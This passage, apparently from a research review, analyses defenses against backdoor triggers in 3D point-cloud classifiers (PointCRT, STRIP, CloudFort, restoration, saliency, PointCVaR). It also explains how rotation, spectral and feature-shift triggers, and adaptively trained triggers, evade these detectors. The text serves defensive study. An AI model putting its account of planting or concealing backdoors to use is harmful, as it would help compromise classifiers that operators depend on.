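PointCRT's code requires XGBoost, presumably as the nonlinear classifier. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It learns from labeled examples, so the detector needs score lists from both poisoned and clean inputs. Hu and colleagues' instructions for the code are to create triggered samples, train a backdoored network on them, and then run the detector. The instructions don't specify how to divide the samples between training and testing the detector.

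An operator who has never seen a poisoned input can't copy this directly. They could instead plant backdoors in a few of their own networks, train a classifier on the score lists from those networks, and hope it also works on the suspect one. *PointCRT*'s claim that the method makes no assumptions about the trigger holds for the score but not for a classifier trained this way, which depends on how closely the attacker's trigger resembles those in its training examples. If none of its poisoned examples change label under corruption, for example, it may learn a single cutoff near the top of the scale and classify inputs with a fragile trigger as clean.

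The clean examples have to match too. Background noise causes five times as many errors in PointNet as in PointNet++. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to PointNet++ grouping only points within a fixed radius, which excludes distant ones. When they trained PointNet on mixtures of two point clouds, its average error rate under the five kinds of noise fell from 32.7% to 18.0%. A score list that is normal for one network may therefore be abnormal for another, even if neither has a backdoor. The premise that clean robustness is stable is plausible for networks with the same architecture and training, but this benchmark doesn't support extending it to networks that differ in either.

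*CloudFort* criticizes PointCRT for needing clean reference samples, which rules it out for anyone who has only a poisoned data set. For an operator this is a minor problem, since a few hundred trusted scans are much easier to obtain than the attacker's trigger. The operator could even do without poisoned examples by measuring how far a new score list *s* lies from the average *μ* of the clean ones:

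$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

Here *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the clean lists, which accounts for how much each entry normally varies and which entries vary together. This distance would increase with deviations in either direction. It would also flag unusual clean objects, so it would probably raise more false alarms than a classifier trained on the right trigger.

### Results and a re-test

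Hu and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.934 and an F1 above 0.864 in *PointCRT*, with an improvement of 18% to 28% on ModelNet40. Feng and colleagues later ran PointCRT on five attacks as part of their evaluation of SPBA. Their scores, multiplied by 100, are:

| Attack | Trigger | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I | inserted ball | 95.94 | 97.52 |
| IRBA | local deformation | 93.98 | 95.75 |
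| IBAPC | spectral, whole shape | 92.84 | 92.93 |
| SPBA | spectral, patches | 87.76 | 87.89 |
| PointBA-O | rotation by 10° | 72.89 | 77.76 |

The paper calls the rotation attack "PointBA-C" in these results, apparently by mistake. Without that attack, the AUCs average 93.5, almost exactly the original paper's figure, so the re-test largely confirms PointCRT's performance on the other four attacks. The re-test is also the best evidence so far that a defense can detect triggers that only move points. The location search can't find IRBA or IBAPC at all, but PointCRT ranks a poisoned input above a clean one more than 90% of the time for both.

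Gao, Bai and colleagues designed IRBA to resist outlier removal and random rotation, but a triggered input evidently still responds differently from a clean one across 13 kinds of corruption.

The rotation result is much worse than it may look from its AUC of 77.76. If half of the test inputs were poisoned, a detector that flagged every input would have an F1 of 66.7 (50% precision and 100% recall). PointCRT's F1 of 72.89 would be only slightly better.

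The model of competing evidence suggests a reason. A ball is separate from the chair, so corruption can damage one and spare the other. A rotation is a property of the whole chair, so a 10° turn stays visible as long as enough points remain to recognize the chair, even if they are noisy, thinned out or slightly bent. Noise and changes in density therefore weaken the trigger and the object together. With *α* = *β*, the condition *βb* > *αa* reduces to *b* > *a*, which held before the corruption. The label therefore lasts about as long as that of a clean object, and most entries in the score list look normal.

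Only the rotation entry, and perhaps the shear entry, should respond specifically to this trigger, but the rotation entry has two problems. Clean networks already make many errors when objects turn by up to 15°, so clean inputs often have low values there. A rotation backdoor lowers those values further, because the test may turn a clean chair by about the attacker's angle and activate the backdoor. The clean chair then changes to the target label, while the poisoned chair may lose it. The score records only that the label changed, so the two cases look alike. Recording the new labels would help here too, just as a sweep over rotations depends on which class the errors go to.

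Rotation is also the easiest trigger for a developer to remove. In tests by Feng and colleagues, randomly rotating training samples around the vertical axis cut PointBA-O's success rate to 7.66% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Random rotations around all three axes left a success rate of 30.51%, perhaps because the samples then varied less consistently around the vertical axis. PointCRT's weakness on rotation is therefore less serious for someone who trains the network in-house. An operator who buys a network cannot control how it was trained, and an attacker selling one has no reason to include these rotations. This operator could sensibly supplement PointCRT by testing the network on a range of rotations before deployment.

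The lower score for SPBA probably has a different cause. SPBA applies the same perturbation to 16 patches, so damage to some of them leaves the rest intact. In an earlier version of their evaluation, Feng and colleagues applied the trained trigger to only eight patches at test time, and it still succeeded 83.35% of the time on average across four architectures. When they restricted IBAPC's trigger to half of the shape, its success rate fell to 68.56% for the smooth half and 48.27% for the complex half. SPBA's redundancy should make a poisoned input respond more evenly to local damage, much as a clean object does.

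None of these results show how often PointCRT would raise false alarms on real scans. The published code is set up for ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, whose shapes are complete, whereas real scans show only one side of an object. Sun and colleagues measured average error rates across six networks of 55.0% under occlusion and 71.6% under simulated LiDAR scanning. Those networks were trained on complete shapes, and one trained on real scans should do better. Even so, many scans will probably start close to a decision boundary and change label under mild corruption. A detector trained on complete shapes could mistake these scans for poisoned inputs.

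### Triggers trained to survive corruption

A trigger can become robust even if the attacker isn't trying to evade a detector. If a developer adds noise to the training data, the poisoned samples receive it too, and the network learns to recognize the trigger despite the noise. Feng and colleagues found that the success rates of all five attacks were between 90.03% and 98.70% after training with random jitter, and between 94.85% and 99.39% after training with random removal of up to 20% of the points. Such ordinary training could shift the score lists of both poisoned and clean inputs.

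Gao, Xia and Pan design their attack to withstand corruption. It uses what they call affinity between categories to influence where a sample's features move under corruption, and adversarial perturbations to distort the decision boundary. They report a high success rate and greater robustness to corruption than earlier attacks.

Making a trigger more robust doesn't necessarily hide it from PointCRT. In the simple model, the attacker could make *b* so large that *βb* stays above *αa* under every corruption. The triggered input would then never change label, and all its scores would be six. TeCo would miss it because the standard deviation would be zero. For PointNet, however, a six for background noise should be very unusual, since clean objects rarely keep their label under that corruption. The PointCRT classifier would still need to have learned from clean inputs, or from similar triggers,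 that a six there is abnormal.

To evade detection, a trigger must therefore be as robust as a clean object and no more. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of attack against TeCo by adding a penalty during training. For every corruption and severity, they measured how much the network's output changes on a triggered image and on the clean version of that image, and penalized the difference. The attacker must control training to do this. Liu and colleagues tried several penalty weights on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the results for the smallest.

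| Attack on images | TeCo's AUC, ordinary → adapted | Attack success rate, % | Clean accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a visible patch | 0.911 → 0.675 | 95.0 → 30.0 | 91.5 → 85.5 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0.939 → 0.867 | 98.9 → 94.8 | 92.9 → 89.6 |
| SSBA, a different invisible pattern for each image | 0.868 → 0.591 | 97.2 → 91.7 | 92.7 → 89.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers can partly avoid TeCo but sacrifice performance. The patch does become nearly useless. With SSBA, however, the attacker loses 5.5 percentage points of success and 2.9 of clean accuracy and reduces the detector to little better than chance, a trade many attackers would accept. But the evasion was unreliable. With the same weight on two other data sets, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, TeCo still detected the adapted SSBA attack with an AUC of about 0.91.

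Attackers who train the network themselves, as with IBAPC and SPBA, should be able to use the same penalty on point clouds. It would be a harder test for PointCRT than for TeCo, because the penalty is designed to match the response to each corruption, not just the overall spread. However, the attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiment trained against exactly the corruptions the detector used, and an operator could keep the choice of corruptions secret or change it from time to time. The attacker would then need a trigger that imitates clean behavior under corruptions that weren't used in training.

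## Tests that mix, cut away or rebuild the input

Corruption tests damage an input gradually and record how much damage it takes to change the predicted label. Other methods change the input more drastically. STRIP adds a second object to the cloud, CloudFort deletes whole regions, and cross-modal object restoration replaces the cloud with a rebuilt one. STRIP, like PointCRT, only flags suspicious inputs. CloudFort and restoration also try to produce the correct label, which would let an operator keep using a network known to have a backdoor.

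### Adding clean objects

STRIP was published for images in 2019. To test an input *X*, the operator superimposes *N* clean samples *Y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Y<sub>N</sub>* on it, one at a time, and measures how undecided the network is about each mixture. For point clouds, the simplest mixture is the union of the two sets of points. With *p<sub>k</sub>* for the probability that the network gives class *k*, the score is the average entropy

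$$H(X) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(X \cup Y_n)\,\log_2 p_k(X \cup Y_n)$$

STRIP mixes an input with other objects and flags it if the network's predictions have unusually low entropy. A clean chair mixed with a lamp should produce an uncertain prediction. If the network gives each of those two classes a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 38 classes of ModelNet40, the entropy is 2.57 bits. If the chair carries a trigger that survives the mixing, the network might give the target class 0.97 whatever the second object is. With the rest again spread evenly, the entropy is 0.35 bits. The operator can set the entropy threshold on clean inputs, for example so that 1% of them fall below it.

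In 2024, Ning and colleagues ran STRIP on PointNets trained on KITTI and on ModelNet10, the ten-class version of ModelNet40. STRIP worked on PointBA-I, the attack that inserts a ball, because poisoned and clean inputs had clearly different entropies, but it failed on SRBA, their own feature-shift attack, where the two entropy distributions nearly coincided. They compared the distributions on a plot, which gives no error rates.

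Their explanation is that mixing disrupts the feature shift but not the ball, so a mixture containing a shifted object gets varying labels, as a clean one would. PointNet's max pooling suggests how this happens. Apart from the effect of the alignment networks, adding an object can raise a pooled value but never lower it. A ball raises certain values, which stay raised in the mixture. Shifting the normals of existing points also removes the values those points supplied, and the clean object can restore many of them. If the network learned to recognize the trigger partly by the absence of those values, the trigger is no longer present in the mixture. A rotated or deformed object should lose its trigger in the same way, since the added object is neither rotated nor deformed, but the plot covers only the ball and the feature shift.

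The formula averages the entropies of separate predictions, so it ignores whether they agree. If a network confidently labels one mixture "lamp" and the next "sofa", the score is low, even though the changing labels indicate a clean input. Averaging the probabilities over all mixtures before computing a single entropy would correct this without extra computation.

Ning and colleagues also tried to counter their own trigger by adding Gaussian noise to the normals or intensities of every point. When they added it at test time, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy both varied widely between repetitions, and the noise helped only when it happened to cancel the shift. Adding noise during training was more effective, but only when the attacker had shifted all 1,024 points. The success rate then fell to 39% on ModelNet10 and 33% on KITTI, but it stayed between 73% and 84% when the attacker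 had shifted between 200 and 800 points. This may be because noise applied to the whole cloud resembles a shift of the whole cloud, so the network learns to ignore both. An attacker can avoid this effect by leaving some points unshifted.

STRIP needs *N* evaluations per input, a supply of clean samples and the network's probabilities, not just its labels. It doesn't affect clean accuracy unless the operator discards flagged inputs, in which case the loss equals the false alarm rate. It doesn't indicate the correct label.

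### Deleting one octant at a time

*CloudFort*, from 2024, describes a defense that needs no clean samples, training data or probabilities. Three planes through the center of the cloud, *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = 0, divide space into eight octants. The operator deletes the points in one octant, records the network's label, restores the points and repeats this for the other seven. If the trigger is a small ball attached to the object, one of the eight deletions should remove it and reveal the true class, while the other seven leave it in place and still produce the target class.

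With a single partition, a deletion may remove a part that the network needs to recognize the object, such as the back of a chair, or leave an incomplete shape that resembles another class. CloudFort therefore repeats the procedure with the planes turned by 45° around the *x*-axis, then the *y*-axis and then the *z*-axis. This gives 32 reduced clouds, or 33 network evaluations including the original.

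The rule for combining the labels uses two counts. Let *γ* be the number of partitions, out of four, in which the eight labels are not all the same, and *δ* the number of different labels among all 32. CloudFort reports a trigger if

$$\gamma \ge 3 \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \le \gamma$$

The first condition requires most partitions to contain a deletion that changes the label. The second excludes objects whose labels scatter over many classes, which suggests a fragile shape rather than a trigger. If CloudFort finds no trigger, it keeps the network's original label. Otherwise, it outputs the label that occurs closest to four times, because the true class should appear once in each partition.

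A majority vote would fail here, since seven eighths of the reduced clouds still contain the ball. CloudFort instead trusts a particular minority.

### Locating a compact trigger

Suppose a person carries a ball of radius 0.04 centered at (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), and the network labels the cloud "car". In the ideal case, one deletion per partition changes the label to "person":

| Partition | Cutting planes | Region whose deletion gives "person" |
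|---|---|---|
| Standard | *x* = 0, *y* = 0, *z* = 0 | *x* > 0, *y* > 0, *z* > 0 |
| Turned around *x* | *x* = 0, *y* = *z*, *y* = −*z* | *x* > 0, *z* > *y*, *z* > −*y* |
| Turned around *y* | *y* = 0, *x* = *z*, *x* = −*z* | *y* > 0, *z* > *x*, *z* > −*x* |
| Turned around *z* | *z* = 0, *x* = *y*, *x* = −*y* | *z* > 0, *x* > *y*, *x* > −*y* |

There are 28 votes for "car" and four for "person", so *γ* = 4 and *δ* = 2. CloudFort reports a trigger and outputs "person".

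The same answers also give the ball's approximate location. The first row alone places it in one octant, and all four rows together require *z* > *x* > *y* > 0. The nine different planes divide space into 48 equal wedges, so this region covers about 2% of all directions from the center. CloudFort only counts labels, but an operator could use this information. Smaller cuts inside the wedge would narrow the location further, with one evaluation per cut. If flagged inputs of different shapes repeatedly give the same wedge, that is also evidence of a planted trigger with a fixed position.

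However, CloudFort can miss a ball that lies across its partition planes. The planes *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = 0 each belong to two of the four partitions. If one of these planes passes through the ball, no single deletion in its two partitions removes the whole ball. If half a ball is enough to activate the backdoor, *γ* is then at most 2 and CloudFort reports no trigger. A ball centered at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where Feng and colleagues put theirs when they reproduced PointBA-I, lies on three of the diagonal planes. Only the standard partition can remove it whole, so *γ* might be just 1. Rotating the planes by random angles for every input would eliminate these fixed blind spots without extra evaluations.

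### What CloudFort achieved

The experiments tested one attack, the inserted cluster of Xiang and colleagues, against PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on ModelNet40. The trigger was a random sphere of 32 points, planted separately for each of eight pairs of source and target classes. Without a defense, this attack succeeded at least 87% of the time in its original tests. The table gives the results with CloudFort as percentages averaged over the pairs. "Restored" is the share of triggered objects that get their true label back.

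| Network | ASR, seven pairs | Restored, seven pairs | ASR, car → plant | Restored, car → plant | Clean accuracy, eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 5.4 | 86.6 | 94 | 2 | 81.1 |
| PointNet++ | 2.1 | 93.3 | 76 | 24 | 84.3 |
| DGCNN | 4.0 | 86.3 | 63 | 12 | 79.9 |

For seven of the eight pairs, CloudFort nearly eliminates the backdoor and usually recovers the true class. The averages are somewhat rough because small ModelNet40 classes, such as person and laptop, have only 20 test objects each, so one object changes the result for such a pair by five percentage points.

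*CloudFort* calls the clean accuracy high, but it is well below what these architectures usually reach. Ning and colleagues' clean networks scored 90.3% (PointNet), 92.3% (PointNet++) and 92.1% (DGCNN), which suggests a loss of 8 to 12 percentage points. This estimate compares separate training runs, and *CloudFort* trains with random rotation and jitter, so part of the difference may have other causes.

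The voting rule explains the loss. Suppose a clean chair gets 27 votes for "chair" and five for "stool", with at least one "stool" vote in three of the partitions. Then *γ* = 3 and *δ* = 2, so CloudFort reports a trigger and outputs "stool", because five is closer to four than 27 is. Whenever the correct label has a clear majority, a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one. An operator who can leave some objects unlabeled could treat the alarm as a warning and ignore the replacement label.

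In a simplified version of CloudFort with only the standard partition, the average attack success rate over the seven pairs was 2.7% on PointNet, 2.1% on PointNet++ and 7.7% on DGCNN. Adding the other three partitions thus improved protection only on DGCNN. They mainly improved clean accuracy, by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points, but raised the number of evaluations per input from nine to 33.

Removing outlying points takes much less computation because it needs no extra evaluations. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it cut the success rate of an inserted ball on PointNet++ from 98.87% to 46.47%. For four attacks that move existing points, it changed the success rates by less than two percentage points. CloudFort's figures for inserted clusters are far better, even though Xiang and colleagues had designed their cluster to resist this kind of filter.

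### Why cars remained plants

*CloudFort* attributes the failure on the eighth pair to similarity between cars and plants. To check this, the team planted two more backdoors in PointNet with cars as the source class. After the defense, the attack success rate was 6% when the target was a flower pot and 18% when it was a bathtub. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, one car lay among the plants, but cars didn't overlap with flower pots or bathtubs.

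One misplaced car is weak evidence about the cause of a failure that affects 94% of triggered cars. The attacker also optimizes the trigger's location for each pair, so the three attacks probably differ in where the ball sits near the cars as well as in target class. A ball cut by one of the shared planes would produce the same failure on all three networks, as happened here. Moving the ball while keeping the target class fixed would distinguish the two explanations, as would rotating the planes. The test with a single partition might also have helped, but it left out this pair.

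### Triggers that survive every cut

CloudFort depends on a deletion that removes the trigger and leaves most of the object. A rotation trigger allows no such deletion. Cutting an octant out of a rotated chair leaves a rotated chair with a piece missing, and every remaining point is still turned by the attacker's angle. Formally, for a rotation matrix *A* and a deleted region *R*,

$$(XA) \setminus R = (X \setminus RA^{-1})\,A$$

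so each of the 32 reduced clouds is itself a triggered sample. If the network gives all of them the target label, then *γ* = 0, and CloudFort declares the input clean and outputs the attacker's label.

Distributed deformations have the same effect to a lesser degree. IRBA warps the whole object, so every cut leaves some warped points. SPBA moves 452 points on average. If these are spread evenly, deleting an octant leaves about 396 of them. A feature shift on a spread-out subset of points also survives, because each octant contains only a fraction of those points.

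Published tests of CloudFort don't include any of these attacks, so the prediction is based on geometry. Experiments by Feng and colleagues give it some indirect support. When they trained networks on clouds with points randomly removed, rotation, IRBA and the two spectral attacks stayed effective with up to 20% of each cloud missing, which is more than an average octant contains. But training on incomplete clouds may have made the backdoors more tolerant of missing points.

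Smaller samples don't solve the problem. *CloudFort* describes an earlier defense, PointGuard, which classifies random subsets of the points and takes a vote over the predictions. If the trigger is a 32-point ball added to 1,024 ordinary points, a subset of 16 points misses it 61% of the time, so most votes can come from subsets without the trigger. If the trigger moves 452 points, the chance that a subset contains none of them is below one in 10,000, and if it rotates the whole cloud, the chance is zero. Such small subsets also lose detail, and *CloudFort* reports that PointGuard often reduces accuracy on normal inputs unacceptably.

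Scanned objects are also difficult to test this way because a scanner captures only the near side, which might occupy four of the eight octants. Deleting one of those four removes a quarter of the points on average, while deleting an empty octant leaves the input unchanged. Distant objects have few points to begin with. Parsons and Li (2026) present a backdoor attack on LiDAR detectors in *Mirage* and warn that aggressive filtering or thinning would erase the sparse returns from pedestrians and cyclists, the objects that their attack endangers. They base this on analysis and ran no defenses, but the same concern applies to deleting octants.

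### Rebuilding the object from another source

A defense that replaces every point doesn't have to identify the ones the attacker changed. Lian and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with cross-modal object restoration. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the method removes a trigger by reconstructing the point cloud using cues from another type of data. Feng and colleagues give no success rates for it in their overview and did not include it when they tested SPBA against defenses.

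Unlike CloudFort, this approach requires a second source of information about each object, such as a photograph, and a network that can turn it into a shape. But the classifier has to label only one cloud, the rebuilt one. Restoration repairs the input but doesn't detect anything by itself. To detect triggers, the operator could also classify the original cloud and raise an alarm if the two labels differ. The effect on clean accuracy depends on how faithfully the network rebuilds ordinary objects, since the classifier can't use any detail the network loses.

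This should work better when the second source doesn't contain the trigger. If the attacker edited only the point cloud file, a photograph still shows the original object, so the rebuilt cloud can leave out an inserted ball or a spectral perturbation. If a person physically carries a ball, the photograph shows the ball as well, and the restoration network has to distinguish it from the person. If the second source is a picture rendered from the suspect cloud, a rotated chair is also rotated in the picture, so the trigger can survive unless the network also returns objects to a standard pose.

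Reconstruction may work best against a fine spectral trigger, which consists of small surface irregularities that a network trained on clean shapes would tend to smooth out. A warp like IRBA's changes the proportions of the whole object, and a faithful reconstruction could preserve that change as a natural variation. These expectations are based on how the triggers work, not on experimental results.

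Feature-shift triggers need separate treatment because a rebuilt set of coordinates has no normals or intensities. The operator can compute new normals from the rebuilt surface, which discards the attacker's shift. In any dense cloud, the positions of neighboring points determine the normals, apart from their sign, so the operator can also recompute them without rebuilding the cloud and compare them with the ones supplied. Ning and colleagues did not test this check. The operator can't recompute intensity this way, because it depends on the material as well as the shape.

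Rebuilding could also add iBA's trigger to every clean object if the restoration network leaves traces like those of iBA's autoencoder. The restoration network might also have a backdoor of the kind that *Information Blackhole* studies, where the attacker controls the output shape instead of a label. An operator who downloads a restoration network to protect a suspect classifier therefore has to trust a second model whose training data they have never seen.

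## Finding trigger points through critical points and saliency

An operator who has the network's weights can look for a trigger by computing which points determined the label, without cutting up or rebuilding the input. If those points form a small ball beside a chair, they are probably the trigger. This works well for inserted balls, but the results for other triggers are much weaker, and most are pictures of a few objects.

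### Which points survive max pooling

In column *k* of PointNet's features, the point that wins the max pooling is

$$i^*(k) = \arg\max_i\, h_k(x_i)$$

and the critical points of the cloud are the winners of all *K* columns:

$$C = \{\,x_{i^*(k)} \;:\; k = 1,\dots,K\,\}$$

One point can have the maximum value in several columns, so *C* is usually smaller than *K*. Qi and colleagues proved that the label stays the same if every critical point remains and no added point exceeds the pooled value in any column.

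This invented example has three chair points, one inserted point and three features. Suppose the target class's score exceeds the "chair" score by 3*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>3</sub>, where *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub> are the pooled feature values.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Target's lead without this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chair) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
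| B (chair) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C (chair) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D (inserted) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Pooled value | 0.8, from D | 0.9, from A | 0.7, from B | 0.8 with all four points |

A, B and D are critical. C doesn't have the largest value in any column, so deleting it changes nothing. Deleting D restores the label "chair". But deleting B, which is also critical, has little effect, because C then has the largest value in the third column, 0.6. The set of critical points therefore doesn't show how much each one matters.

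### Why a critical trigger point is weak evidence

Xiang and colleagues took one poisoned example from each of their 36 attacks and ran it through the backdoored PointNet. In all 36 clouds, some of the inserted points were critical. They present this as confirmation that the networks had learned the backdoor.

Some inserted points have to be critical for the trigger to act. If none of them has the largest value in any column of the final max pooling, the global feature is the same as without the ball, and so is the label. The exception is that the alignment networks have their own max pooling, so an inserted point could change the matrices they predict, and thereby the label, without being critical in the final pooling.

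The reverse inference fails because critical points are so common. *Learning to Sample* (2018), which describes a network that learns to pick small, informative subsets of a cloud, reports that clean ModelNet40 objects have an average of 429 critical points out of 1,024, or 42%. About 16 of the attacker's 32 points survive random sampling. If each had an independent 42% chance of being critical, none of the 16 would be critical in only about one cloud in 6,000. Neighboring points are not independent, but 36 out of 36 is still roughly the result to expect from points with no special influence. The pictures also cover only backdoored networks. A clean PointNet might well select points from the same ball, because the chair has no points there.

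Critical points are also easy to replace. When *Learning to Sample* deleted all of them from every test object, PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, because the points with the second-highest values took their place, as C does in the example. Similarly, if a defender deletes only the critical points inside a ball, neighboring points may replace them.

The number of columns in which a point supplies the maximum is a more informative measure, and it averages 2.4 per critical point. Keeping only the 256 points with the highest counts gave 86.3% accuracy, close to the 87.3% for complete clouds. Keeping only 64 gave 45.6%, below the 49.4% for 64 evenly spread points. An operator could check whether one compact cluster supplies the maximum in an unusual number of columns, but this count doesn't reflect how strongly the final classifier weights each column.

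The operator has to run this analysis on the suspect network, because two networks can have very different critical points for the same cloud. The definition also doesn't suit PointNet++ or DGCNN, whose features combine several points before the final pooling, so they need a different measure of importance.

### Moving a point to the center

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, define a point's contribution as the increase in the classification loss when the point is missing:

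$$\mathcal{L}(X \setminus \{x_i\}) - \mathcal{L}(X)$$

A positive contribution means that the point supports the label used to compute the loss. Measuring it directly requires deleting the point and running the network again, once for every point. Deletion is also all-or-nothing, so it has no gradient. Zheng and colleagues instead slide the point toward the center of the cloud, defined as the median of each coordinate. The center should reveal little about an object's shape, so moving a point there should have nearly the same effect as deleting it. They tested this on thousands of clouds by comparing two versions of each, one with 100 of the 1,024 points deleted and one with the same 100 moved to the center. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time.

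With *r<sub>i</sub>* for the point's distance from the center, the saliency score in their experiments is

$$s_i = -\,r_i^2\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i}$$

A single backward pass through the network scores every point. One factor of *r<sub>i</sub>* turns the slope into an estimate of how much the loss changes over the whole distance to the center. The other comes from a rescaling that Zheng and colleagues chose, and gives outer points more weight. This happens to help detect inserted balls. The ball that Feng and colleagues use lies about 0.87 from the origin, so each of its points scores 4.7 times as high as a chair point with the same slope at a distance of 0.4.

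The saliency scores identify influential points better than critical points do. Deleting the 200 highest-scoring points from each ModelNet40 object, recomputing the scores after every few deletions, reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%. The best strategy based on critical points reduced it to 58.1%, and random deletion only to 87.7%.

### Grad-CAM for points

Grad-CAM is a method for highlighting the parts of an image that support a particular class. Bian and colleagues adapted it to DGCNN. Let *A<sub>jk</sub>* be feature *k* of point *j* after the network's feature layers, and *p<sub>c</sub>* the network's confidence in class *c*. The method first measures how much each feature raises that confidence, then scores each point by how strongly it has those features:

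$$w_k = \sum_j \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{jk}}, \qquad S_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A_{jk}\Big)$$

The saliency map measures sensitivity to a point's position, whereas Grad-CAM uses the network's internal features. Grad-CAM can therefore also reflect normals or reflection intensity if the network uses them.

Both methods require the operator to choose a class. Bian and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on the backdoored network exposed the ball only when they computed it for the attacker's target class. The operator doesn't know the target in advance but can use the predicted label, which is the target whenever the attack works. If the operator computed the saliency map for the object's true class instead, the ball should get a negative score, because it increases the loss for that class.

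Reversing the sign of the gradients for the target class highlighted the parts of the object that the trigger had suppressed. In one case, the object was a bed and the target class was also "bed", so the trigger wasn't needed to get that label. Grad-CAM still highlighted the ball and ignored the bed.

Bian and colleagues also noticed that a backdoored network no longer highlighted the usual areas of clean objects. If this were true in general, a defender could recognize a backdoored network without any triggered inputs. They illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

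### What the published pictures show

Three groups used these methods to test their own attacks, with an inserted ball for comparison:

| Trigger | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted ball | saliency map | ball clearly marked | Feng and colleagues, Bian and colleagues |
| Inserted ball | 3D Grad-CAM | ball clearly marked | Bian and colleagues, Ning and colleagues |
| Rotation (PointBA-O) | 3D Grad-CAM | hard to locate | Bian and colleagues |
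| Autoencoder residue (iBA) | saliency map and 3D Grad-CAM | hard to locate | Bian and colleagues |
| Spectral, patches (SPBA) | saliency map | similar to a clean network's map | Feng and colleagues |
| Feature shift (SRBA) | 3D Grad-CAM | scattered, as on clean objects | Ning and colleagues |

The agreement on the ball is convincing because three groups found it with two methods. The other results are harder to judge because they come from groups that wanted to show their triggers escape detection, and each rests on a visual impression of a few samples. None of the groups reports how often the method detects a poisoned input or wrongly flags a clean one.

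The number of marked points also affects what a viewer can see. Feng and colleagues mark the 40 points with the highest saliency. Their ball has about 31 points, so 40 marks can cover all of it. SPBA moves an average of 452 points, so 40 marks can cover at most 9% of them. If the network ignored the trigger and the marks fell at random, about 18 would still land on moved points, and a viewer can't distinguish that from a result slightly above chance. Bian and colleagues mark only the top 2%, or about 20 points.

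A detection rate would require a numerical score. Scoring how tightly the most salient points cluster would be simplest, but it would cause false alarms. Zheng and colleagues found that the most salient points of ordinary objects also cluster, often on parts people would use to recognize the object. A better sign of an inserted trigger would be a salient cluster that recurs in the same place on flagged inputs of different shapes, as with the wedges that CloudFort's deletions reveal.

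Saliency could also reveal the trigger's shape and size, which the location search does not determine. On a real triggered input, it marks the attacker's points, so the operator can see whether they form a ball, a half sphere or something else.

### Deleting the riskiest points

Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PointCVaR*, use gradients to remove suspicious points before classification. The first author, Xinke Li, had also led the work on PointBA. The method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, assigns each point a risk that reflects how much a small change to that point would affect a score *S*:

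$$r_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \frac{\lVert \partial S / \partial x_i^{(l)} \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_{F^{(l)}} S \rVert_F}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the point's feature vector at layer *l*, *F*<sup>(*l*)</sup> contains the vectors of all points at that layer, and *L* is the number of layers in the average. The input coordinates count as the first layer. The denominator prevents layers with large gradients from dominating. *S* combines the classification loss with a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced.

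Most points have a low risk and a few have a very high one. To describe this tail, the method borrows a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The value at risk, VaR<sub>α</sub>, is the level that a share *α* of the points do not exceed, and CVaR is the average risk at or above that level:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\,]$$

For 1,024 points and *α* = 0.99, this is the average over roughly the ten riskiest points. The defense gives each point a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* of 1 (keep) or 0 (delete) and looks for the weights that make the tail as small as possible while keeping at least a share *δ* of the points:

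$$\min_{w}\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w_1r_1,\dots,w_Nr_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \ge \delta N$$

Allowing fractional weights turns this into a linear program, which standard software can solve. A quicker approximation assumes that the risks stay the same as points are deleted, in which case deleting the riskiest points reduces the tail most. The algorithm therefore finds the risk threshold that separates the top 1 − *δ* of the points and deletes the points above it. Its running time is proportional to the number of points.

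However, the risks change as points disappear. The multi-step version deletes two or three points, recomputes the risks and repeats this 20 times, removing 5% of the cloud in total, whereas the single-step version removes 8% at once. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, on ModelNet40 objects with an inserted sphere. PCT is a transformer for point clouds, and GDANet is a newer network that processes sharp and smooth parts of a shape separately.

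| Network | No defense | Statistical outlier removal | Random sampling | PointCVaR, one step | PointCVaR, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 85.7 |
| DGCNN | 4.1 | 14.6 | 61.4 | 83.7 | 88.6 |
| PCT | 4.1 | 55.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 87.7 |
| GDANet | 4.1 | 37.3 | 78.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

The 4.1% in the second column probably means the attack succeeded on every object. Several ModelNet40 classes each have 100 of the 2,468 test objects, so a network that always outputs one such class is right 4.1% of the time.

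The single-step version fails on PointNet even though it deletes more points than the multi-step version (about 82 versus about 51). Max pooling is probably the reason, because it passes gradients back only to the critical points, which makes the rest of the sphere appear almost harmless. Once the first deletion removes the critical points, others in the sphere take their place. Li and colleagues found that five rounds raised PointNet's accuracy to only 35.8%. In the other three networks, each point's features also depend on other points, which probably spreads the risk over the whole sphere.

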